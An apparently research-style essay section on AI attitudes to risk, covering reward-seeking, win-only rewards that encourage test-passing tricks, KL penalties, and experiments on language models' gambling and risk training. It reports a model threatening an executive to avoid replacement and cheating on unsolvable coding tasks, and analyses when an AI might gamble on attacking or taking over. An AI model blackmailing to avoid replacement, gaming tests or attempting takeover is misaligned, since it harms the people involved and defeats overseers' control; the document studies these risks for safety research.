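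Developers often limit the size of each adjustment to keep training stable. If no result can count as more than 1,000 units above the baseline, attacking scores about −99.9 on average, so training discourages attacking however long it runs. But like a ceiling on utility, the limit doesn't prevent the gamble when cooperating yields 0. A failed attack then scores 0 and a successful one scores 1,000, so the average adjustment still favours attacking.

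### Reward and the goals of the trained system

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not be an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is reward, at least if it was trained with policy-gradient methods. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led the robot to pick up the rubbish, and these are probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out that pressing the button would produce reward, it has no particular motive to press it, because training never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed.

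Turner adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the goal is the only red object, a system that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward. A policy can also earn the highest possible average reward without calculating averages. For example, a system can do this by always taking the blue option if that option is always best.

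In the discussion of Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to score higher by choosing actions for their expected reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour the first approach. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a system that learns from human ratings. If it can almost always score slightly higher by predicting what the rater will like, training constantly pushes it to do so. Steve Byrnes answered that a system might come to want task completion early on, before it has met cases where completing the task and getting the most reward require different actions. Richard Ngo added that training may stop before it has removed such a goal.

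Whether reward is the optimization target also depends on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted online, reports the writer Gwern's objection that it is for a broad range of algorithms. This is clearest for programs that search ahead for the action with the highest predicted reward.

Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he says he had overlooked that language models have already learned the concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the outset.

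### Payoffs that learners never see

A learner that knows only its own experience is unlikely to discover that the test gamble has a high average payoff. The chance of attacking 1,000 times without a single success is

(1 − 0.0001)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 90%.

Out of 100 such learners, about 90 would value attacking at zero. The other ten would see at least one success and value it at a million units or more, at least ten times its true average. So most learners would come to avoid the long shot, and a few would greatly overvalue it.

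Training makes the discovery even harder because the system must first try the attack. If it initially attacks once in a million episodes, it will need about ten billion episodes, on average, before one attack succeeds. Each failure also makes it less likely to try again.

### The hot-stove effect

Learners also tend to abandon an option after a few bad results. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while one that underestimates it avoids it and so never finds out. This biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options.

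*Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (Niv, Joel and colleagues, 2002) reports a bias against risk in simulated bees. A small neural network controlled each bee, and the bees that gathered the most nectar produced the next generation. After 500 generations, the researchers offered the bees a choice between blue flowers that always held 0.5 microlitres and yellow flowers that held 1 microlitre half the time and nothing the other half. The averages were equal, but the bees clearly preferred the blue flowers.

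The bees learned by a rule close to

new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward − old estimate),

where η is the learning rate. It evolved to about 0.8, because the flowers' contents changed during a bee's life and a fast learner adapted sooner. At that rate, a bee that expects 0.5 microlitres and finds an empty yellow flower lowers its estimate to 0.1. It then goes to blue flowers, so it rarely learns that the next yellow flower is full.

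Bees that had evolved with only steady flowers showed the same preference the first time they met variable ones. They had no declining utility for nectar, so the usual explanation of risk aversion does not apply. Niv and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of the learning rule, that a bee with any learning rate above zero visits the variable flower less than half the time, and that faster learning makes it more cautious.

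The bias can also arise when learning is slower. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied a standard algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. They gave it a safe option that always paid 0 and risky ones equally likely to gain or lose. They proved that if the random choices become rarer at a suitable rate, the probability of choosing the safe option approaches 1. In simulations, the preference lasted a long time even when the risky option was better on average.

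However, such an algorithm eventually finds the better option if it keeps experimenting. Suppose it picks at random between cooperating and attacking in 1% of rounds. On average, it then attacks once in 200 rounds and first succeeds after about two million rounds. From then on it attacks in nearly every round. Such a long run of attacks would be possible only in a simulated environment.

Designers sometimes remove the bias because it makes learning less efficient. One of Haupt and Narayanan's corrections adds a bonus for options that the algorithm has rarely tried, which restores risk neutrality. In the test gamble, a large enough bonus would make the system attack because it had seldom done so. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also weakens the bias, but the learner then persists longer with options that really are bad.

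The bias also does not protect against gambles that usually pay off. Suppose a shortcut earns 110 units 99% of the time and loses 10,000 units otherwise. Its average payoff is only about 9 units, but after 50 tries about 60% of learners have never experienced the loss, so they prefer the shortcut to a sure 100 units. A system that usually gets away with breaking a rule could learn to break it for the same reason.

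### When people learn the odds from experience

People also treat rare events differently when nobody tells them the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 50 students written descriptions of gambles. Another 50 students had to discover the same odds by pressing two buttons as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

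| Choice | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% chance of 32 points, or 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of 32 points, or a sure 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

In the first two rows, students who had sampled the gambles were much less willing to gamble on the rare prize. In the last row, they were much more willing to risk a rare loss, as the shortcut example would suggest.

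Small samples explain much of this. In the second choice, the median student drew from the risky button seven times, and 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize. Across all the problems, students who saw a rare prize less often than its odds implied chose that gamble 23% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw it at least that often.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe a dispute over whether sampling error fully explains the underweighting of rare events, or whether, as some researchers think, people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen. A later review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, confirms that choices from description and experience differ systematically. The dispute matters little for the test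 gamble, because most learners would never see a 1 in 10,000 prize in their samples.

### Odds that a system can read or work out

This protection depends on learning only by trial and error. Arbilly, Motro and colleagues (2011) make a similar point about foraging animals in *Evolution of social learning when high expected payoffs are associated with high risk of failure*. Animals that learn alone are likely to become averse to risk and avoid the best patches, but those in groups can also learn from others.

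A language model has read about millions of other people's gambles. If told that an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of yielding a billion units, it can calculate the average payoff without ever having attacked. Training may strengthen its tendency to make this calculation. If a system faces thousands of choices with odds between 10% and 90%, it may earn the most reward by comparing average payoffs, and the same comparison favours attacking at 1 in 10,000. The reasoning models that Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested could find the best strategy in a simple coin game when told to maximise their returns.

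A system can know the average without having a motive to pursue it, and it may never consider the attack. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues contrast model-based choice, which predicts the results of each action, with model-free choice, which relies on what has earned reward in similar situations. Model-based choice takes far more computation, so people seem to use it for only some decisions and let learned values steer their thoughts away from unpromising plans. Herd and colleagues suggest that an advanced AI might need a similar mixture. In such a system, past failures could steer it away from rebellion before it calculates what rebelling is worth.

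### Rewards for winning alone

A reward that depends only on success has the opposite effect. If a system receives 1 for winning and 0 for everything else, its average reward is its chance of winning, so its best policy is the same as a target-probability agent's. When it is losing, any move that keeps some chance of winning is better than accepting a certain but limited loss.

Many coding tasks have rewards of this kind, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. If a system can't find a real solution, an honest report of failure earns 0, while a trick that passes the tests 5% of the time earns 0.05 on average. Training therefore strengthens the trick. One reader of Turner's later essay asked how much of the cheating by recent coding models comes from pass-or-fail rewards. The example shows how such rewards could encourage cheating, but not how much of it they cause.

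Partial credit gives the system something to lose by gambling. If success earns a reward of 1, a reward of 0.1 for an honest report would make reporting honestly better than a trick that works 5% of the time. Any reward above 0.0001 would make it better than a trick that works once in 10,000 times. But a reward of 0.1 would also encourage the system to give up on honest attempts with less than a 10% chance of success.

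### AlphaGo's fourth game

AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind to play the board game Go, is a well-known example of strange play from a losing position. Its training gave +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. In March 2016 it won the first three games of a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the fourth, it replied badly to Lee's unexpected 78th move. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply around move 87. Several of its next moves baffled commentators because they gave away points for no visible benefit. AlphaGo eventually resigned.

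One explanation is that AlphaGo was gambling. Its reward depended only on whether it won, so losing by 20 points was no worse than losing by one, and giving up points was worthwhile if this raised its chance of winning. The same reward explains why AlphaGo often gave up points to make a lead safer.

But other explanations also fit the bad moves:

- AlphaGo looked only a limited number of moves ahead. By making threats that Lee had to answer, it could push its defeat beyond the point where its search stopped, so that the position seemed better than it was. Programmers call this the horizon effect.
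- When every move has nearly the same poor prospects, small errors in the estimates can decide which one a program picks.
- AlphaGo's search spent little time on replies that its network considered unlikely, so it could overrate a move that had a good answer.

A sensible gamble sets the opponent a difficult problem. Some of AlphaGo's moves had answers that no professional would miss, which suggests errors in its search or its estimates. The win-only reward explains why AlphaGo was willing to lose points, but probably not why it chose those particular moves. KataGo, a later Go program, has a reward for points as well as a larger one for winning, which discourages it from wasting points when the result is no longer in doubt.

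AlphaGo is also imperfect evidence about how learned policies behave, because it combined trained networks with an explicit search for winning moves. That search made it much closer to a maximiser than a system that relies on its trained networks alone.

### Penalties for straying from a reference model

When developers train a language model by reinforcement, they usually start from a copy that has learned to imitate text and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The objective becomes

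average reward − λ × KL(new policy, reference model).

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes its own actions than the reference model does. The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to

reference probability × e<sup>average reward / λ</sup>.

Suppose the reference model attacks one time in a million, as in the quantilizer example. A new policy that always attacks diverges from it by only ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. With a payment of 100 units, attacking gains 99,900 units on average, so the best policy attacks more than half the time unless λ is above about 7,200. A prize ten times larger would require a λ about ten times larger, so a large enough prize can outweigh this penalty, just as it can outweigh Kosoy's.

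A fixed limit on the divergence is also much looser than a quantilizer's bound. A limit of 1 would let the system attack about 9.5% of the time, or 95,000 times as often as the reference model. A 0.01-quantilizer could attack at most 100 times as often as the reference model.

The penalty does far more to prevent a nothing-to-lose gamble when rewards have a ceiling. Suppose winning earns 1, failure and shutdown earn 0, and λ is 0.1. Attacking earns 0.0001 on average, so the best policy multiplies the probability of attacking by e<sup>0.001</sup>, an increase of about 0.1%. Without the penalty, this small advantage would make the best policy attack every time. The penalty protects less as the odds of a successful attack improve. If success were certain, the probability of attacking would rise about 22,000-fold, to roughly 2%.

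These figures describe the best possible policy in situations that training covers. A system can stay close to the reference model throughout training and still behave differently from it in new situations. The penalty also preserves any tendency to gamble that the reference model already has.

### Training for a different attitude to risk

Developers can also change the objective so that it is no longer neutral about risk. A common choice replaces the average reward with

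(1/β) × ln(average of e<sup>β × reward</sup>).

A negative β makes the agent cautious. At β = −0.01, it has the same preferences as CARA with α = 0.01 and values an attack in the test gamble at about 0.01 units. A positive β makes it seek risk, and at β = 0.01 it values the attack at about 999,999,000 units, almost as much as the whole prize for certain.

*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes five agents, with values of β from −1 to 1, each trained on many tasks that offered a guaranteed payoff and a risky one. As β rose, the agents mostly went from taking risks only for a higher expected payoff to taking them even for a lower one. The agent with β at 0, which should have been risk-neutral, was slightly risk-averse.

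An agent's attitude to risk may make little difference if training contains few meaningful risks. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that cautious and neutral agents behaved almost identically in a simulated grid world, while risk-seeking ones explored too much and performed worse. The agents' attitude to risk applied only to uncertainty about how the grid world worked, and experience gradually removed that uncertainty.

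A cautious objective therefore discourages payoff-driven gambles, provided that the system applies what it learned from ordinary risks to enormous ones. But like a CARA utility function, it doesn't remove the motive for nothing-to-lose gambles.

### Heuristics or a single goal?

If training gives a system a single goal, the system can work out how a new opportunity serves that goal. A collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb for particular situations, may not include one that the opportunity triggers. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a single goal is plausible because a way of thinking that applies everywhere is reinforced in more situations. It also acknowledges that a patchwork of motives could earn just as much reward.

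An agent's single goal could be reward itself. Redwood Research expects a system that wants high reward on its current task to ignore anything that would benefit it only after the task ends, so a takeover that needs months is useless to it if the task ends within the hour. But such a system may readily try small, desperate schemes, such as interfering with its own scoring, because it has no later chance to wait for and might not care what happens after it is caught. If it treated its whole period of use as one long task, it would have more reason to attempt a takeover.

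| What training has left in the system | When cooperating pays 100 units | When the alternative is shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Probably does its usual work | Depends on which habits the situation triggers |
| A desire for reward on the current task | Cooperates if this earns full reward | Attacks if winning could raise its reward before the task ends |
| A goal that is linear in resources | Attacks | Attacks |

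Learned heuristics can also lead an agent to take desperate gambles. A coding system that has learned to try anything when its tests keep failing might respond to an approaching shutdown in the same way. It could then carry out, from habit, the same attack that another agent might choose by calculating expected utility.

Training most strongly penalises systems that attack at poor odds. Such a system is likely to attack during training, fail and receive a penalty, which makes further attacks less likely. Systems that never attack avoid the penalty, as do those that wait until they can win. Good behaviour in training is therefore some evidence that a system isn't inclined to take long shots, but much weaker evidence that it has no goal it would fight for.

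Redwood Research suggests testing for reward-seeking by honestly offering a system control of its own training inside an isolated computer, to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that wants only immediate reward should accept, but it might suspect a trick and refuse. If developers trained it to pass such tests, it might learn to distrust every offer.

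## What do language models do when offered long shots?

Researchers can ask language models, which are learned policies, to choose between gambles. They haven't offered them the test gamble, but they have studied several parts of it. Their experiments cover even bets, bids for very rare prizes, caution that models learn from small sums, repeated bad bets, and behaviour under threat of failure or replacement. AI companies replace their models every few months, so nearly all these results are about models that are no longer the best available.

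### Sure sums and even bets

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. The amounts were gains or losses of £0.20 to £12, and each model did the task in 30 simulated runs.

| Model | Took the gamble when its average payoff was higher | Took it when its average payoff was lower |
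|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% to 99.9% | 0.2% to 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

The ninth model, GPT-4o-mini, was the most reckless, taking the gamble 53.6% of the time even when its average payoff was lower than the sure amount. Most of the others came fairly close to choosing by expected value, as the linear maximiser does. They were slightly cautious, usually taking the sure amount when the gamble's average payoff was equal to it.

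A prospect-theory formula best fitted the choices of eight language models, but their loss aversion was weak. They weighted losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily as equal gains, while people weight them about twice as heavily. Every gamble was a 50-50 bet, so the experiment can't show whether the models overweight small chances.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each gain or loss would feel. When GPT-5-nano rated one amount at a time, its ratings rose roughly with the amount to the power of 0.2 or less, so small sums got nearly the same ratings as large ones. When it rated all the amounts together, the exponent was 0.98. An expected-utility maximiser with an exponent of 0.2 would value the attack in the test gamble at far less than one unit, and one with an exponent of 0.98 at about 83,000 units. The models' ratings did not reliably predict their choices better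 than the sums of money did.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports that risky choices differ between models that reason at length and ordinary conversational ones. The study compared 20 models with a matched group of people, giving the odds either in words or through a record of past results.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models that had to answer immediately, with a single letter. Each question offered two investment portfolios, described by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ. The researchers fitted the choices to the formula

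value = μ − β × (σ<sup>2</sup> + μ<sup>2</sup>),

where a larger β means more caution. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other has a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 40%. By these estimates, Qwen would usually choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

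The models almost always ranked portfolios consistently, and they never preferred one that was worse in both respects. But irrelevant details could affect close decisions. When the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured the one in a particular position in the list. Adding a third, clearly worse portfolio also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two over the other.

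The formula describes choices between ordinary investments, with returns of 2% to 18%, and can't reliably predict responses to enormous prizes such as a billion units. With Qwen's β, the value of a guaranteed return rises until the return reaches about 160% and then falls, so the formula implies that the model would choose to double its money rather than multiply it by a thousand.

### Rare and enormous prizes

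The St. Petersburg game comes much closer to a payoff-driven long shot, because its high average payoff depends on prizes that almost nobody wins. Huang, Chen and colleagues asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play (*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, 2026). The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded by newer models. The researchers asked each model each question 30 times at a setting that lets its answers vary, and 10 times at one that keeps them nearly constant.

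At the first setting, 26 of the 28 models gave a finite sum. The median was $10, a low offer like those people make. On this evidence, most models seem averse to long shots.

Capping the game at 20 tosses reduced its expected value from infinity to $21, and 26 models bid in line with that figure. Prizes with odds longer than 1 in 10,000 make up about $8 of the $21. A player who ignored such small chances would have bid about $13, so these models seem to have counted them in full. They also raised their bids even though the cap removed the largest prizes, which makes no sense if the $10 bids reflected a considered view of the original game.

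In another version, the researchers told each model that it had $10,000 and could play 100 times, paying the same price each time. At the first setting, 13 of the 28 models bid the maximum of $100 a game. A player who paid that much would usually win back only about a tenth of the $10,000 and would have a 1% to 2% chance of breaking even.

In a third version, the models could play only once and had either $100 or $10,000. Huang and colleagues classed 13 models as bidding nearly everything they had. Someone who pays $10,000 for one game has a 1 in 8,192 chance of getting the money back, because the first 13 tosses must all come up tails. That is almost the same chance as in the test gamble, and the player gives up something valuable to take it.

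This is the most direct evidence that some language models will accept a payoff-driven long shot, at least a hypothetical one. But the models had to answer with only a number, and most could not reason first. Their answers need not reflect a stable attitude to risk. A model might name a large sum because it recognises a mathematics problem with an infinite answer, or $10 because people who discuss the puzzle usually suggest small amounts.

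Asking the models to imagine they were human had a modest effect. Huang and colleagues compared 112 sets of answers with and without this instruction, at the setting that keeps answers nearly constant. The number that followed a human pattern rose from 13 to 27, but about two-thirds of the 112 sets stayed in the same category.

### From small stakes to astronomical ones

Developers can train a model to be more cautious, but they can't train it on real chances to take over the world. Forethought's plan to pay risk-averse AIs therefore depends on whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Alibaba released in 2025.

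The training gambles had prizes of up to $100, and the most extreme test gambles extended the range of prizes to 98 orders of magnitude. Since a sum like 10<sup>70</sup> dollars is meaningless in today's economy, the model was instructed to treat it as a correspondingly vast quantity of resources.

Each question had an option that the researchers called "cooperate", with a higher chance of a moderate payoff, and one they called "rebel", with a lower chance of a far larger payoff. The aim was to make the model choose like a CARA agent with α = 0.01. The researchers tried four ways of doing this:

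- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate 1,000 worked answers.
- Tie training did the same, but replaced 300 of the questions with ones in which two or three options were equally good.
- Direct preference optimisation used 600 pairs of answers and trained the model to favour the cautious answer over the one with the highest expected value.
- Activation steering left the model's parameters alone and altered its internal activity as it answered.

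| Method | Chose "cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

Learning from prizes of $100 or less clearly changed how the model responded to unimaginably large ones. The effect also appeared in larger and smaller Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta, and it partly carried over to gambles over computing time, lives saved and money for a user. Activation steering was the least reliable method. In one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues found that it worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models but better on Llama.

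A 70% rate is still far too low for safety. A model that made ten such choices independently would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating every time. Zhang and colleagues judge the effect too inconsistent to rely on. They had more success training a reward model, which scores answers instead of producing them. It ranked cautious reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, but comparing two finished answers is easier than making the right choice.

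The risky options in these tests need not be long shots. Dhoot and colleagues reproduce a medium-stakes question in which the model has $70,000 in the bank. One option offers an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and the other a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble fails, the model loses its savings. The second option pays about 48 times as much on average, but the CARA agent takes the first because it is less likely to lose everything. Such a question tests whether the model will take more risk for a huge prize, not how it treats a chance of 1 in 10,000. The tests also don't cover gambles taken with nothing to lose, because cooperating always offers a reasonable chance of payment.

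Developers can sometimes change a model's attitude to risk with very little data. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues made GPT-4o, since superseded, choose cautiously with only 32 examples. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to match levels of risk aversion chosen in advance. It is therefore fairly easy to change how a model answers familiar questions, but harder to make the change hold elsewhere.

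### Training a cautious character

In September 2026, Dhoot and colleagues tried describing a cautious character instead of showing the model cautious choices. They wrote short first-person descriptions of an agent that is averse to risk with its own resources but still accepts a plainly good bet. They then trained each model to respond the way a copy of it did with the description in its instructions. The training situations were open-ended, on topics such as personal finance and research budgets, and none was a choice between two options with numerical odds.

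They applied this to two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. The tests then changed the form of the decision. In some, the model had to act by calling a software tool. Others replaced numerical odds with words such as "likely" or let the model divide a budget as it wished.

On these altered tests, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the choice that suited the target agent 90% and 95% of the time. Qwen models trained on the original gambles did so 46% to 57% of the time. When there was no list of options, models trained on the gambles often put their whole budget into the risky choice. Some of them had apparently learned to answer a certain kind of question without becoming generally reluctant to gamble.

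The advantage did not extend to the Gemma models, where training on the gambles worked as well or better. The character-trained version of the larger Gemma model also became too cautious. It answered without calculating and refused favourable bets in every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. A model this cautious might turn down the test gamble, but it might also prefer a small theft to a less certain payment, as Forethought fears.

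On all four models, statements about what the agent is like worked better than rules for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

As a side effect, the training made all four models prefer immediate rewards more strongly. This could weaken deals in which developers promise to pay later, since a model that cares less about the future would need a larger promise. It might also make a slow takeover less attractive. The experiment did not test either possibility.

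### Slot machines

The experiments so far mostly involve single choices. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave four models $100 each and let them play a slot machine until they stopped or ran out of money. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it lost 10% on average. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose a stake between $5 and $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, under 32 sets of instructions.

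| Model | Went bankrupt with fixed bets | Went bankrupt when choosing its bets | Average loss when choosing its bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $27.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $11.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $51.77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $7.41 |

All four are small, inexpensive models that their developers have since replaced. They also gambled differently. Gemini made about four bets per game, at roughly $45 each, while Claude made more than 27 smaller ones.

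Part of the difference in bankruptcies between fixed and chosen bets is arithmetic. A player who starts with $100 and stakes $10 at a time has to lose at least ten bets to go bankrupt, and with fixed bets the models stopped after an average of two to six. A player who can stake the full $100 may lose it all on one bet.

Lee and colleagues measured loss-chasing by how often a model raised its stake after losing. Their index of irrationality combined this with the average share of its money that the model bet and how often it bet half or more. Models that scored higher on the index went bankrupt more often, partly because the index counts large bets, which themselves make bankruptcy more likely.

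The models chased wins more than losses. After a single win they raised their stakes 14.5% of the time, and after five wins in a row 22%. After losses they did so only 7% to 10% of the time, however long the losing streak. They were also more likely to stop after losing than after winning. An agent that gambled from need would instead tend to bet more boldly as its position worsened. However, the instructions included a warning whenever a model had lost three times in a row, which may have discouraged it from chasing losses.

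The instructions had a large effect. Models went bankrupt more often when told to double their money to $200 or to maximise their rewards, and slightly less often when reminded that they would lose about 70% of the time.

Large bets can be sensible for a model told to reach $200. Bold play, which starts with a bet of $50, reaches $200 about 45% of the time and otherwise ends in bankruptcy. No other strategy has a better chance of success, yet the index would count that first bet as extreme. Some of the bankruptcies may therefore come from following instructions rather than from anything like addiction. The instruction to maximise rewards does not justify large bets, because the way to maximise rewards is not to play.

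Lee and colleagues then examined a fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, which went bankrupt in 211 of 6,400 games. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, to compare the features active before bankruptcies with those active when the model chose to stop. They found 441 features that changed the model's behaviour when altered, of which 361 made it safer and 80 made it riskier. In risky situations, substituting typical values of the safe features raised its stopping rate by 28.4% and cut bankruptcies by 14.2%. Substituting those of the risky features raised bankruptcies by 11.7%. The decision to continue or stop therefore depends partly on features that researchers can find and change, at least in this small model.

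The slot machine experiment tests repeated bad bets rather than rare large prizes. A linear maximiser would refuse every bet on this machine but would attack in the test gamble, so a model's behaviour at the machine gives little indication of how it would respond to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion units.

### Failure and replacement

Nothing-to-lose gambles are harder to study with lotteries, because a model couldn't use the money even if it won. Some experiments instead put a model in a situation where it is failing at its task or about to be replaced.

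Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal signs of desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic has since superseded. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To find a direction in the network's activity for each emotion, they averaged the activity as the model processed that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. The "desperate" direction became active, for example, when a user described losing a job and receiving an eviction notice. The researchers stress that this doesn't show that the model feels anything.

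They then tracked this signal during safety tests. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It learned that it was about to be replaced and found compromising information about the executive in charge. The signal rose sharply as the model considered how little time it had left and decided to threaten the executive.

The researchers tested whether the signal affected the decision by strengthening it artificially, which is called steering. According to Anthropic's summary of the research (2026), an early version of the model resorted to threats in 22% of runs without steering. Strengthening "desperate" raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. The version Anthropic released rarely behaves this way.

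The results were similar when the model faced programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. The desperation signal grew after each failed attempt, jumped when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests. Strengthening the signal made the model cheat more often. Sometimes its written reasoning showed no trace of emotion when it cheated, so developers who looked only for agitated language would miss such cases.

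These results resemble a nothing-to-lose gamble, since the model turned to drastic measures when the ordinary options had run out. But the experiments gave no odds of success. The model may have thought its threat was likely to work, and a cheat that passes the tests isn't a long shot. A proper experiment would vary both the chance of success and what the model could expect if it accepted replacement or admitted failure. If the model stopped misbehaving when it had a better alternative, but not when the odds got longer, that would be good evidence that it gambles when it has nothing to lose.

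It is also unclear what the desperation signal represents. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that it may track the situation rather than an emotion. People use desperate language about someone running out of options, so a representation of that situation would look much like one of desperation. The model may then do what people and characters in its training text tend to do in that situation.

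Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, where the model was trying to prove something unprovable, the desperation signal fell once it settled on a trivial answer, and signals for hope and satisfaction rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. The signals seem to have followed whether the model had a way forward rather than whether it had succeeded. In other tests of the same model, strengthening positive emotions made destructive actions more common and strengthening negative ones made them rarer, so distress does not explain misconduct in general.

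Steering shows that the desperation signal can influence behaviour, but strengthening it might work by making the model act as though its situation were desperate. Peiris proposes checking whether other features linked to cheating become active before the desperation signal. If they do, desperation is probably not the cause. The answer would affect how developers try to prevent cheating. Making a model calmer might change its tone without changing what it does, while giving it an acceptable way out would change the situation.

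### From stated choices to real opportunities

Choosing an option that researchers have named "rebel" in a lottery is very different from rebelling. In the example that Dhoot and colleagues reproduce, the model's creators offer it both gambles and invite it to pick whichever it prefers, and taking the larger prize harms and deceives nobody. A model might therefore choose by expected value in a lottery and still refuse to attack, because of what Carlsmith calls inhibition. A model that chooses cautiously in a lottery might also act recklessly during a long task, without treating the action as a gamble.

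A lottery also states the odds and the prizes, whereas a model with a real opportunity would have to notice it and estimate its own chance of success. If it put that chance at 60% when it was 1 in 10,000, it could take a desperate long shot even if it would refuse odds it knew were poor. Training a model to be risk-averse does not correct this mistake.

Another weakness is that the stakes are hypothetical. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) points out that people become more cautious when an experimenter multiplies real payoffs, but not when the payoffs are imaginary. It is an open question whether a language model treats any such task as real. If it does not, its answers about astronomical sums may reflect only what it has learned about lottery questions.

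Experimenters can test a model with small real stakes, for example by giving it a small budget and letting it keep what it wins. This would show whether its choices match its stated preferences when little is at risk. Giving it a real chance to seize enormous resources would be too dangerous, so a developer would still have to infer its response to a large prize from its responses to small ones.

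## Can an agent that is not a maximiser turn into one?

Even if a developer knew exactly how an agent responds to long shots, the agent might later follow a different rule. It could rewrite its own code, build another agent to act for it, or reason its way to a new method of choosing. Further training by its developers could also change how it chooses. An agent that refuses the test gamble offers little protection if it tends to turn into one that accepts it.

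An agent is reflectively stable if it keeps its own decision rule when it could change it. Maximisers usually have good reason to keep theirs. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) explains that an agent wants its future self to work towards the same goal, because this makes success more likely. A linear maximiser would lose resources on average by becoming a satisficer. A capped-utility agent is also a maximiser, so it has the same kind of reason to keep its cap.

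An agent that becomes a maximiser won't necessarily take long shots, because that depends on what it maximises. For example, a maximiser with capped utility still refuses the test gamble when cooperating yields 100 or 50 units.

### How a satisficer could become a maximiser

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong considered an expected-value satisficer that can modify itself. A maximiser with the same utility function would do at least as well on average as any plan the satisficer has for reaching its target, unless others punish agents specifically for being maximisers. If the plan is complicated and self-modification is easy, the simplest way to reach the target may be to become a maximiser and let the new self work out the details. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers write exceedingly good rules against this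 kind of self-modification.

A ban on self-modification would not be enough. Readers pointed out that a satisficer could build a separate maximiser to gather resources, which might keep running after the satisficer had met its goal. A machine that made paperclips and copies of itself could also be extremely dangerous without being close to a maximiser. Armstrong agreed that a rule against creating a maximiser "or something similar" would be very hard to write.

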